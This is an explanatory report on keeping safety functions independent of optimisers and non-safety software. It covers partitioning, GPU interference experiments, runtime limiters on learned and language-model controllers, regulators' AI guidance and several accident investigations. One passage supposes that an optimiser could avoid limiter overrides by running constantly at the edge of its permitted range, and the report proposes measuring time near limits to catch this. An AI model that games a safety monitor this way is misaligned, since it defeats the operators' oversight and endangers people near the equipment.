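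A graphics processor that runs a language model continuously would break this rule, because its reads take memory bandwidth from whichever partition is running. Designers could follow the rule by running the model only in its own time slot, but the model would then be idle most of the time.

A standard interface does not guarantee good partitioning either. ARINC 653 is the usual interface standard for partitioned aircraft systems, but Rapita Systems, which sells tools for checking the timing of aircraft software, quotes a warning that complying with it does not assure "robust partitioning". Similarly, AUTOSAR's Classic platform for cars has well-developed safeguards against interference, but *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) reports significant difficulties in achieving the same protection on the newer Adaptive platform.

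### What a proof of non-interference establishes

Rushby also considers whether mathematical proofs from computer security could support partitioning. Security engineers want to show that a program with secret data cannot pass any of it to a program without clearance. Under Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer's definition of non-interference, no information has reached the program without clearance if it would have behaved identically had the program with secret data done nothing.

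The same idea applies to the voice assistant and the collision warning. Treat the computer as a machine that changes state with each input. Let α be any sequence of inputs to the two programs, and let α′ be the same sequence with all the assistant's inputs removed. If run(α) is the state the machine reaches after α, non-interference requires that

output(run(α), w) = output(run(α′), w)

for every sequence α and every input w to the warning program. Nobody can test every sequence, but engineers can prove the equation by checking three conditions on single steps. Two states "look the same" to the warning program if everything it can read is identical in both.

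- If two states look the same to the warning program, it responds to the same input with the same output in both.
- If two states look the same to the warning program, they still do after the machine receives the same input in both.
- An input to the assistant leaves the state looking the same to the warning program.

The proof compares two runs from the same starting state, one with the assistant's inputs and one without them. The third condition ensures that the assistant's inputs change nothing visible to the warning program. The second ensures that the inputs common to both runs keep the visible parts of the two states the same. Those parts therefore match at the end, so by the first condition the warning program's outputs are the same in both runs.

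This proof is much stronger evidence than a set of tests because it covers every possible sequence, including those nobody thought of. But it applies to the model of the computer described above, which has no clock. If the assistant delayed every warning by 100 milliseconds, the outputs would be the same and the proof would still hold. Engineers would need to include time in the model or show separately that the assistant cannot cause delays.

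If the assistant is allowed to send data to the warning program, the basic definition also fails to distinguish a proper message from a fault that overwrites private data, because it specifies only whether one program may influence the other. A more complicated version treats the message buffer as a third component and allows influence only through it, which Rushby finds artificial. Proofs about separate systems also may not carry over to a combination of them, because under some definitions two systems can each satisfy non-interference while the combined system does not.

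### Experiments with shared processors

Software timing on shared hardware was a concern long before AI. Rushby noted in 1999 that features designed to speed up processors could make the worst-case time twice the average. Researchers later developed ways to regulate memory access on multicore chips. MemGuard, from 2013, gives each core a budget of memory accesses, while SiGAMMA, from 2017, blocks the graphics processor's memory traffic during critical work on the CPU cores.

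In *Ripple*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested how a language model affects time-critical robot software on Nvidia's DGX Spark, a small computer whose CPU and graphics processor share one memory. The robot software mapped obstacles, matched sensor points, estimated distances from two cameras and searched a database. These tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long when the language model was running on the graphics processor. When they repeated the test on a server with an H200 graphics processor, which has its own memory, the tasks did not slow down.

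The language model was working normally throughout. An 8-billion-parameter model reads about 15 gigabytes from memory to produce one token (a word or part of a word), while each robot task moves at most 1.6 gigabytes per cycle. Cutting the model from 48 of the graphics processor's compute units to 8 helped very little, because even a few units can use a large share of the memory bandwidth. The Spark also has no counters that show how much bandwidth each program uses, and no direct way to limit that use.

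The same slowdown would increase the collision warning's 60 milliseconds to between 102 and 150, over its limit of 100. The time limits that AUTOSAR describes could make things worse. The assistant's work on the graphics processor might not count towards any limit on the ordinary cores, while the warning program, slowed by waiting for memory, could exceed its own limit. The operating system could then stop the warning program rather than the assistant.

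Pausing the language model whenever a robot task was active did not solve the problem, because the pause took effect only after the model had finished its current pass, which could last longer than the task's deadline. In one test, the worst-affected task still missed 84.8% of its deadlines. Zhang and Ma's system, Ripple, divides each pass into short pieces and releases a piece only if every active task has enough time to spare. It kept missed deadlines below 2% in all the combinations they tested. SiGAMMA did so only when the deadlines were loose.

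The researchers also injected extra programs that read memory constantly. Ripple adjusted, and one closely watched task missed about 1% of its deadlines or fewer. With the adjustment switched off, the task missed 60% to 67%. This is good evidence that software can control much of the interference, but a 2% limit on missed deadlines is far looser than a safety function may need. For a task that runs ten times a second, it allows a missed deadline every five seconds. Many robots can tolerate that if the next cycle is on time. Ripple is about 16,000 lines of Python, and if a safety argument relied on it, that code would have to be developed to the same grade as the task it protects.

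*Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) compared running a medical AI model on the graphics processor of a shared chip with running it on the chip's ordinary cores. On the graphics processor, the model took about 10.6 milliseconds however busy the ordinary cores were. On the ordinary cores, its average time rose from 33 milliseconds at 25% load to 74 milliseconds at 75% load. Under a combination of stresses, about a quarter of the results took longer than the 100-millisecond limit, and the slowest 1% took more than 165 milliseconds. The model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so testing accuracy alone would not have revealed the delays.

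The researchers attribute the steady timing to isolated memory access and reserved bandwidth for the graphics processor. This fits Zhang and Ma's finding that the graphics processor tends to win when it competes with the ordinary cores for memory. However, the medical experiment tested memory pressure by filling up to 90% of the memory, which does not necessarily use much bandwidth. Timing might be less steady on a device where other programs constantly read from memory.

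Moving a safety function to the graphics processor can also expose it to other programs there. The medical model did not slow down with up to four neighbours, but several experiments have found slowdowns even when each program had its own compute units:

- *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) measured the language model Llama 3.1 8B on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. A neighbour that copied data made it up to 1.3 times slower. The two still shared a cache and the main memory.
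- *Mosaic* (2026) found that one program became 1.3 times slower and another 2 times slower.
- *PairSight* (2026) split the compute units between two neural networks. Operations that mainly calculate hardly slowed down, but a single operation could be almost unaffected by one neighbour and more than 2 times slower beside another.

*Mosaic* also found that the neighbour with the most memory traffic did not always cause the largest slowdown, partly because reading and writing have different effects. Engineers testing the collision warning therefore need to try different kinds of load, not just the heaviest, and repeat the tests when an update changes the assistant's model.

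These experiments show that a program can pass every check on its memory accesses and processor time and still slow a safety function to less than half its normal speed. They measured delays rather than injuries, and they loaded the hardware heavily on purpose, so they do not show how often a real product would miss a critical deadline. The most reliable remedy was separate memory, which adds to the cost and size of the computer.

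### Influence outside the computer

Functions that run on separate computers can still affect each other through the equipment they control. Older airliners had one computer for the autothrottle, which controls engine thrust, and another for the autopilot, which controls pitch. Thrust and pitch both affect an aircraft's speed and flight path, so each system kept disturbing the other, especially in turbulence. Rushby argues that separating these functions led to complicated control modes that confused pilots, and that the two would be easier to coordinate on a shared computer.

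In a later presentation, *Composition of Critical Properties*, Rushby accepts that in most systems almost every component can affect every other indirectly, but recommends concentrating on direct interactions, including the unintended consequences of channels that designers added deliberately. For example, the voice assistant might use a cabin camera to judge whether the driver is watching the road, and the collision warning might wait slightly longer for an attentive driver. If the assistant misjudges a driver who is looking at a phone, its message still arrives on time with the right counter and checksum, but it delays the warning. The designers could prevent this by allowing the message to make warnings earlier but never later.

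The assistant can also affect safety by distracting the driver. A driver reading its answer on the screen may need the collision warning more often, and may brake later when it sounds. Giving the warning its own chip, power supply and loudspeaker would not change either effect.

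## Optimisers run behind independent limits

Running an optimiser and a safety function on separate computers can stop the optimiser from disabling the safety function, but not from giving the equipment a dangerous command. The case for clean separation is therefore strongest when the design also includes an independent limit. The optimiser may propose any action, but a simpler system lets it through only if the equipment will stay within a safe range. Engineers then need safety-grade evidence only for the simpler system, however complicated the optimiser is.

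### How the limit works

Suppose an optimiser proposes a new target pressure every minute for a chemical tank that must stay below 100 bar. A separate limiter measures the pressure, predicts what it would be a minute later under the new target, and allows the target if the result is acceptable. Otherwise it substitutes the nearest acceptable target. If no target is acceptable, or the limiter loses its sensor reading, it switches to a fallback, such as closing the inlet.

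Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule that tightens as the equipment approaches the limit. If h is the distance to the limit, each step must satisfy

h(next) ≥ (1 − η) × h(now)

where η is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. For the tank, h is 100 minus the pressure. If η is 0.2, a tank at 80 bar may rise to 84 bar by the next check, but a tank at 95 bar may rise only to 96.

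If h starts at zero or above and every step obeys the rule, h can never become negative. This is true whatever the optimiser proposes, but the argument needs four conditions:

- **A known safe range.** Engineers must know which states are dangerous, including dangerous combinations of settings that are harmless separately.
- **Reliable measurement.** If the sensor reads 80 bar when the pressure is 95, the limiter will allow a rise that takes the tank almost to its limit.
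- **Time to intervene.** A check every five minutes cannot prevent a pressure surge that takes two.
- **A safe fallback.** A boiler can turn off its burner, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air.

The fallback strongly affects what engineers can prove. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) tested two kinds of limiter on a simulated robot car. One checked each action by simulating what would happen next, relying on the fact that the car is safe once it stops, and allowed no violations. The other used a neural network to estimate whether the car was safe. It greatly reduced violations during training but had no formal guarantee.

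### Automatic train operation

Railways have used this arrangement for decades, including on London's Victoria line since it opened in 1968. An automatic train operation program accelerates, coasts and brakes to keep to the timetable and save energy. A separate protection system calculates how far the train may travel and its maximum speed at each point. It applies the brakes if the train goes too fast, whatever the driving program commands. Engineers typically build the protection system to SIL 4 and the driving program to a much lower grade, or none.

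Trains meet the four conditions unusually well. The safe range consists mainly of a speed limit for each position on the track, and the train can measure its speed and position. The protection system calculates braking curves in advance, and these determine when it must act. Stopping is nearly always safe, although a tunnel fire is an exception. The weakest assumption is probably the one about grip. If wet leaves make the rails more slippery than the braking curve allows for, the train may run past its stopping point even though the protection system acted on time.

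The protection covers collisions between trains and derailments from excessive speed. It generally does not detect a fallen tree, a person on the track or a coat caught in a door. Some metros have an interlock that keeps the doors closed until the train stops at a platform, but somebody or something still has to check that nobody is trapped before the train leaves. On many lines a driver stays in the cab to do this and to watch the track.

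Removing the driver can change how the driving program affects safety. If the program stops the train two metres past its mark, a driver can keep the doors shut, so the error causes only a delay. On a driverless train, a door might open beyond the end of the platform unless another safety function prevents it. The railway therefore needs extra protection, such as an interlock that checks the train's position or screen doors along the platform edge, even though the driving program and the train protection have not changed.

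A driving program that brakes later to save time may trigger the protection system more often. The train still stops safely, but sudden braking can throw standing passengers to the floor.

### Experiments with learned optimisers

Most experiments on learned optimisers use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns which earn the highest numerical reward. Developers can discourage dangerous actions by subtracting a penalty from the reward. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, points out that such penalties give no hard guarantee at each step. Developers can also cap the average penalty over many runs, but according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), this still permits individual violations.

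A controller that performs well on average can still do very badly on some days. In a simulated electricity system, *PowerZooJax* (2026) found that a learned controller without a constraint had the lowest average operating cost, at £1.58 million a day. But in its worst runs, the penalty for overloaded equipment was more than ten times the average. Every method in the comparison caused some overloads, including those that aimed to prevent them.

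*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) compared a penalty with an enforced limit in a simulation of heating a bedroom in a Swiss apartment. The reward penalised high electricity costs and temperatures outside 23.5°C to 25°C. In some versions, the grid operator could ask the apartment to change its energy use by up to 30% for several hours.

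The limiter divides the remaining energy allowance by the remaining time and caps the heating slightly above that average. It tightens the cap towards the end of the period. The table gives the results for one month, with comfort violations in degree-hours, so an hour spent two degrees too cold counts as two.

| Controller | Comfort violations (degree-hours) | Energy (kWh) | Cost (Swiss francs) |
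|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat rules | 97.12 | 134.62 | 40.75 |
| Learned, without grid requests | 75.62 | 67.95 | 21.41 |
| Learned, with a penalty for missing requests | 100.56 | 63.68 | 18.07 |
| Learned, with enforced requests | 103.56 | 69.02 | 19.42 |

The penalty alone did not make the controller meet every request, but the limiter did. Enforcement raised the cost by 7% and comfort violations by 3%, which are small increases for the certainty that every request is met. However, the limiter only enforces the agreement with the grid operator and doesn't guarantee that the people in the bedroom stay warm. It allows somewhat more heating when the room is cold, but it sets no minimum temperature. In a frail person's home, engineers would need to add a temperature limit and a rule for which limit takes priority.

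A limiter can also check the decisions of a large language model. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) let a model choose purity targets every five minutes for a simulated distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling. Before each change, a conventional program copied the simulated plant, ran it 30 minutes ahead and checked nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and equipment. If the forecast broke a limit, the program kept the last accepted target.

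In one test, the flow into the column rose by 20%. The limiter blocked none of the model's 120 proposals when the column started from its normal operating point, and 23 and 25 when it started from two other points. In the worst runs at those two points, the limiter reduced the accumulated error in purity by more than 90%. But it could not make the language model a good controller. Without the limiter, the model was about ten times worse than a conventional controller at keeping the column steady after a disturbance, although it was better at moving the column to new targets under unusual conditions.

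The model sometimes abandoned the required purity. The limiter contained the error but did not bring the column back to its target, while a one-line change to the model's instructions reduced such failures from six runs in ten to none. This supports separation, because the limiter bounded the harm and a change to the optimiser fixed the performance. However, this was a simulation in which the limiter had an exact copy of the plant, and a real plant would differ from the limiter's copy.

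Developers can also limit what the learning program can change. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025), the program adjusted only the settings of a standard operating recipe for a chemical process. This avoided the unstable learning that occurred when the program controlled the process directly.

### Missing limits and unfamiliar conditions

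A limiter can fail because nobody gave it the relevant limit, or because the equipment no longer behaves as its designers assumed. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron's experiments on simulated drones show both problems. In one task, a four-rotor drone had to follow a path. The environment set limits on its height, speed, angle and other quantities, but the limiter enforced only a minimum height.

The results below come from 50 test flights for each of five trained controllers, plus 20 each with a drone 5% heavier. The researchers trained one of the other controllers with a fixed penalty for violations and another with a penalty that adjusted itself to meet a target.

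| Controller | Reward | Time steps that broke any limit | Flights that broke the height limit | The same, with 5% more mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 212 | 12.2% | 2% | 100% |
| Fixed penalty | 192 | 0% | 0% | 73% |
| Adjusting penalty | 204 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Independent height limiter | 213 | 12.6% | 0% | 100% |

The limiter prevented every breach of the height limit without reducing reward, but the drone broke the other limits about as often as it did with no safety measures. The obvious remedy would be to add those limits to the limiter, provided it could satisfy them all at once. The controllers trained with penalties avoided these violations because the penalties covered every limit, so penalties and limiters can complement each other.

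The extra mass caused a different failure. The designers had included the height limit, but the drone could vary its thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the extra mass used up half of that. The drone still broke the height limit in every flight after a much more accurate physical model replaced the limiter's learned one. The limiter needed stronger motors or a rule against flying with the extra load.

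Optimisation can lead equipment into unfamiliar conditions. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) simulated a chemical process whose controller learned a model of the plant from one batch to the next. When the goal was economic, the controller moved into regions where it had little data. Without a margin for the uncertainty of its predictions, it broke the limits substantially, and it continued to do so in later batches despite having data from the earlier violations.

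A fallback can also stop being safe. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) simulated the sudden loss of a power line. A learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 50 of 200 steps without a limiter and 158 with one. But the limiter overrode about 24 commands per run, and the busiest line still reached an average peak of 114% of its capacity.

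The likely reason is that rejecting a bad command does not relieve a line that the outage has already overloaded. A different learned controller behind a limiter lasted all 200 steps, with a peak of 85%, and was overridden in about one run in four. If that explanation is right, the limiter was not enough after an outage without a good optimiser, so the optimiser was part of the protection. The evidence is weak, because Malik averaged only 20 runs per controller and describes the fallback in two different ways. On a larger grid without an outage, the controller also lasted just as long with no limiter.

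### From Google's data centres to current deployments

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a well-known industrial example, a cooling system that Google developed with its AI company DeepMind. Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded actions with uncertain predictions and chose the most efficient of the rest.

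The AI system in the cloud then checked each choice against safety constraints that the data centre's operators had written, and the local control system checked it again against its own constraints. Operators could switch the AI off at any time and return to conventional rules. If the AI broke a constraint, the system automatically reverted to a neutral state.

Gamble and Gao reported that the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% to about 30% in nine months. They had kept the AI within a narrow operating range and planned to widen it for greater savings. They did not report how often the local system rejected a command or whether conventional protections acted more often. The results are therefore good evidence of savings but little evidence about whether the risk stayed the same.

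Few results from comparable systems have been published so far. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) write in *DEPLOY-RL* that controllers trained by reinforcement learning rarely reach production in safety-critical processes. In housing, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) counted only 43 days of earlier field tests in the published literature in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*.

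Mulayim and colleagues tested a learned controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller chose the thermostat setting every hour, and a fixed rule prevented any setting below 17°C. It used 20.9% less energy than a constant setting, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.4%. The average indoor temperature was 18.3°C, compared with 19.9°C under the constant setting. Adjusting for the cooler rooms reduced the saving to 8.0%, so more than half of the original saving came from keeping the house cooler.

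The occupants reported discomfort three times. These reports do not mean the fixed rule failed, because it was there to prevent dangerous cold. But the room can get colder than the minimum thermostat setting if the heat pump breaks down or is too weak for the weather.

The controller's model of the house also became physically unrealistic, implying that sunshine cooled the rooms. Failures in outside connections or measurements interrupted the test five times, for about a week in total. Such failures can also mislead an optimiser that learns as it runs, because it may attribute a result to a command that the thermostat never carried out. An independent limit helps because it works even when the optimiser has learned something false.

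### The guidance for operational technology

Operational technology means the computers that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, power stations and traffic signals. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published voluntary advice for operators of this technology, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The advice concludes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

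The agencies accept some use of AI in control systems, but advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop and to set thresholds at which the equipment reverts to conventional automation or manual control. They prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the network. They also warn that adding AI inevitably creates new ways for the whole system to fail, which operators must include in their existing safety procedures.

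This advice supports separating safety decisions from optimisation, but it relies more on human oversight than the argument for independent limits does. Human approval is hard to combine with frequent commands, since a system that acts every five minutes issues 288 a day and few people could examine each one properly. Google's operators asked for the AI to have direct control because carrying out its recommendations took too much effort. It may be more realistic for people to set the limits and investigate the overrides. If the fallback is manual control, operators also need to maintain their skills in it.

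The guidance does not consistently separate safety functions from other functions. Its examples of AI in local controllers include small predictive models that help to maintain "a known safe state", which sounds like a safety function. Another example uses AI to predict when an industrial generator will fail, and the only risk it lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early. A missed warning could be much more serious if the generator supplied a hospital, or if its failure could injure someone nearby.

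### When the original argument stops applying

Retraining an optimiser can affect a limit that is meant to be independent of it, if the limiter relies on a prediction. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron used data from one controller to set a margin intended to cover 95% of their limiter's prediction errors. When they tested newly trained controllers on the path-following task, the margin typically covered only 31%. The new controllers used actions that were rare in the original data, so the predictions were less accurate. Collecting more varied data raised the typical coverage on the drone tasks to between 88% and 96%.

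They also tested finished controllers together with their limiters. If at most 8 of 300 test flights are unsafe, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all flights would be. But the result applies only to one fixed controller under the test conditions. A plant that relied on this method and retrained its optimiser every week would need 300 new trials each time. A 5% chance of an unsafe run would also be far too high for most dangerous equipment.

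A wider operating range raises a similar problem. Jang and colleagues developed a method for deciding whether a trained controller is safe enough to use, with conventional control as the fallback in doubtful cases. In simulations of papermaking and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. Its guarantee applies to a stated mixture of normal and difficult conditions. If the owner later runs the plant faster or uses a different raw material, the approval no longer covers the controller's operation. In the papermaking test, the "safety" limits concerned the paper's weight and moisture, so breaking them would spoil the product rather than hurt anyone.

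A new use can invalidate the argument even if the software, limits and equipment stay the same. The 17°C minimum in Indiana may be reasonable for healthy adults but too low for a newborn.

An owner can detect many such changes by comparing current measurements with those from the period that the original analysis covered.

| Measurement | What a change may reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
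| Overrides per month, sorted by cause | The optimiser proposes more unsafe commands, or its target is too close to a limit | An optimiser that stays just inside the limit |
| Time spent near each limit | The safety margin is shrinking | A hazard for which nobody set a limit |
| Trips of the protective system per month | The optimiser is causing more demands | Changes in very rare events |
| Switches to the fallback | Sensors or connections are failing, or conditions are unfamiliar | A fallback that is no longer safe |
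| Difference between the limiter's predictions and what happened | The limiter's model no longer fits the equipment | A sensor error that affects both figures |

Overrides are usually more frequent than trips, so they can reveal a change sooner. If a limiter normally overrides 20 commands a month and the overrides are independent, chance alone would rarely produce more than 30. A month with 40 would justify an investigation. Real overrides often come in clusters, so the owner should set the threshold using the plant's records.

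In a larger set of Rosenthal's tests, 534 of the limiter's 590 interventions occurred where the required purity was exactly at a safety limit, so the limiter could block even sensible proposals. An engineer who saw only the total might blame the language model for this conflict between the target and the limit. Still, Rosenthal counted 318 of the corrected proposals as actively harmful.

Fewer overrides can mean that an optimiser has become safer. Kushwaha and Abdollahi Biron penalised their drone controllers each time the limiter corrected them, and the trained controllers were nearly safe even with the limiter switched off. But an optimiser could also avoid overrides by running constantly at the edge of the permitted range, where a small disturbance would take it over the limit. Measuring how long the optimiser spends near the limit distinguishes these cases.

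None of these measurements would have detected the discomfort in the Indiana house. On two of the three occasions, both the thermostat setting and the room were at 18°C, above the minimum and in line with what the occupants had asked for. The researchers learned of the discomfort from a survey they had given the occupants to fill in whenever they felt uncomfortable.

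## Accident investigations in which non-safety software played a part

Investigators traced seven accidents or near misses between 2003 and 2025 partly to control, display or driving software, usually software not built as a safety function. Only one, in which an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, involved AI. The other six involved conventional software, so they are evidence about AI only where a learning system would do the same job.

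### A faulty altimeter on Turkish Airlines flight 1951

An autothrottle sets engine thrust to hold the speed the pilots select. It saves them work, and airlines may normally fly a Boeing 737 with the autothrottle out of order, so the aircraft's safety is not supposed to depend on it. On 25 February 2009, a 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport with its autothrottle and autopilot on. The left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, showed −8 feet. The Dutch Safety Board (2010) found that the autothrottle then reduced thrust as if the aircraft were in the last phase of its landing. The aircraft crashed, killing nine people and injuring 120.

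The autothrottle did what its designers had specified for an aircraft at runway height. The autopilot took its height from a second radio altimeter, on the right, which was working properly. It therefore kept following the approach path and, as the Flight Safety Foundation explains, raised the nose to stay on it while the thrust fell. This slowed the aircraft further. Rushby had described ten years earlier how an autothrottle and an autopilot on separate computers can disturb each other, and in this case they were also using different heights.

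The low thrust looked normal at first because air traffic controllers had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. The pilots needed to lose height and speed, so they expected the engines to be near idle. The altimeter failed as the aircraft passed 2,000 feet. The crew added thrust only when the stall warning shook the control column just below 500 feet, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 Feb 2009*.

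The stall warning was the safety function. It had its own sensors, so the false height reading did not disable it, but it left the crew only a few seconds to react. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward. When the captain took over, the autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the pilots had selected full thrust, the wings had stalled and the aircraft was too low to recover.

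The Board concluded that the accident came from "a convergence of circumstances", including the controllers' handling, the altimeter fault and the crew's failure to abandon the approach when procedures required it. Others put more weight on the design. Dekker's study for the Board, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), describes the accident as an "automation surprise", in which the automation does something the crew neither asked for nor expected. Duvar English's *Boeing's responsibility 'buried' in safety report on fatal 2009 Turkish Airlines crash* cites a New York Times investigation, which reported that expert studies withheld from the public had criticised Boeing's design choices and safety assessments.

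This dispute is partly about how to classify the autothrottle. Boeing had received earlier reports of bad altimeter readings affecting autothrottles and had concluded that pilots would have enough warning to recover. Whether the autothrottle was safety-relevant, and so needed special reliability, depends on whether a crew on a busy approach could reasonably be expected to notice and recover in time.

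### The hazard class of MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at steep nose-up angles. AirlineRatings explains that Boeing added a flight control program, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to make the MAX handle like its predecessors. MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was conventional software rather than AI, and its purpose makes it a borderline example of non-safety software. Boeing did not present it as protection against a stall, but aviation rules on handling exist for safety reasons.

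Aircraft makers grade a failure by its effects, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure is allowed to happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) is the Indonesian investigators' official account of the first 737 MAX crash. According to its conclusions, as quoted by AirInsight, Boeing's hazard analysis rated an unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS as "Major" in normal flight. That rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

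Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement immediately and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. Car makers make the same kind of judgement when they rate controllability under ISO 26262. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the most it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but the rating stayed at "Major".

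On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made the nose appear much too high. The flight-control software MCAS used only that one sensor and pushed the nose down. Whenever the pilots corrected it, MCAS acted again a few seconds later. Near the end, the first officer was pulling the control column with 103 pounds of force. The aircraft hit the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, and all 189 people on board died, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

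The same sensor made the pilots' job harder by setting off a false stall warning and contributing to disagreements between the two pilots' instruments, and the manuals did not mention MCAS. The remaining protection was a pair of switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor, but the pilots had to work out that they needed them. In March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used the switches, but then could not turn the stabiliser's hand wheel at the speed they were flying, so they restored the power. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

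The Indonesian investigators blamed several things, including the design, maintenance and the crew's actions. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports their finding that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor, and quotes a former US investigator who also faulted the regulator's oversight.

A defender of clean separation could fairly say that MCAS was misclassified. A stricter rating would probably have led Boeing to use both of the aircraft's sensors, as its later redesign did. But Boeing did rate the function by the consequences of failure, the test engineers recommend for catching mislabelled functions. Its mistake was in predicting how pilots would respond to several alarms at once. A reviewer who accepted that prediction would have accepted the rating, and would have had to repeat the review when Boeing increased MCAS's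 authority.

### Missing information on a power grid and a railway

Software that only informs people can contribute to an accident even though it cannot move anything. In August 2003, the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy used a conventional alarm program to alert its control room to grid faults. Nobody had graded it as a safety function. At about 14:14 on 14 August, the alarms stopped without the operators knowing. According to BTW Media, the first high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected at 15:05:41, and the failure became an uncontrollable regional cascade after another hour of line losses and falling voltage.

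A backup computer took over from the one running the alarms, but it inherited the stalled program and failed as well. The backup therefore gave little protection against the software fault. The grid's automatic relays did disconnect overloaded lines, which protected those lines but shifted their load onto others, and those overloaded in turn. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power.

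*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the North American reliability organisation, traces the blackout to decisions and omissions by people and organisations, including the failure to keep trees away from the lines, and explicitly rejects "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*, the US-Canadian task force concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system around Cleveland, and that the company did not understand how its system was deteriorating.

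NERC's point is a good one, because a utility with trimmed trees and well-trained operators might have got through an afternoon without alarms. But the operators had almost an hour before the first line failed and another hour before the cascade, and a working alarm program would have given them reason to act in that second hour. The program's effect on risk depended on how closely the operators watched the grid without it. The same is true of the grid forecaster that the European Commission's draft guidelines would leave outside the high-risk class.

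The signalling software on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales was supposed to be a safety function, although the case is often grouped with those involving non-safety software. Since 2011 the line has used a pilot version of a European signalling system that sends speed limits to a screen in the driver's cab instead of using lineside signals. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes how four trains ran without their temporary speed restrictions on the morning of 20 October 2017. Nobody was hurt, although one train approached a level crossing at 80 km/h where the limit was 30 km/h.

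The low speed limit gave people at the crossing time to get clear. A train first seen 200 metres away would reach them in 24 seconds at 30 km/h but in only 9 seconds at 80 km/h.

The signalling computer had restarted automatically the evening before and had not uploaded the restrictions. Network Rail's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* adds that a display wrongly showed them as loaded and ready to send. The supplier had intended signallers to check the upload on that display, but a single fault could affect both, so the check was not independent.

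*RAIB report 17/2019 published* (2019), a SimSig forum thread, quotes the investigators' explanation that the system was meant to manage temporary restrictions to SIL 4. Drivers also received weekly notices listing the restrictions, but the investigators warned that staff relied so heavily on the cab display that they might trust it over their memory of the notices. The paper backup had become less useful because the electronic system usually worked. The case is evidence that a high SIL rating does not by itself provide an independent check, but it does not show that an optimising function took on a safety role.

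### Emergency braking switched off in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed a 49-year-old pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Uber's system used AI to recognise objects around the car, and an operator at the wheel was supposed to intervene if the system made a mistake.

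The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the collision but kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, each time the classification changed, the system treated Herzberg as a new object and discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that her path would cross the car's. It also could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk.

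Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, a safety function by any of the usual tests. Uber's engineers disabled it whenever the computer was driving, because Volvo's radar might have interfered with Uber's and the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems gave one. According to Streetsblog California (2019), Uber confirmed to investigators that it had considered the two systems incompatible.

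Switching off one of two functions completely stops them from interfering with each other, but here it also removed a safety barrier. Volvo later simulated the crash 20 times, varying the pedestrian's movements slightly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 simulations and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but the margin is large.

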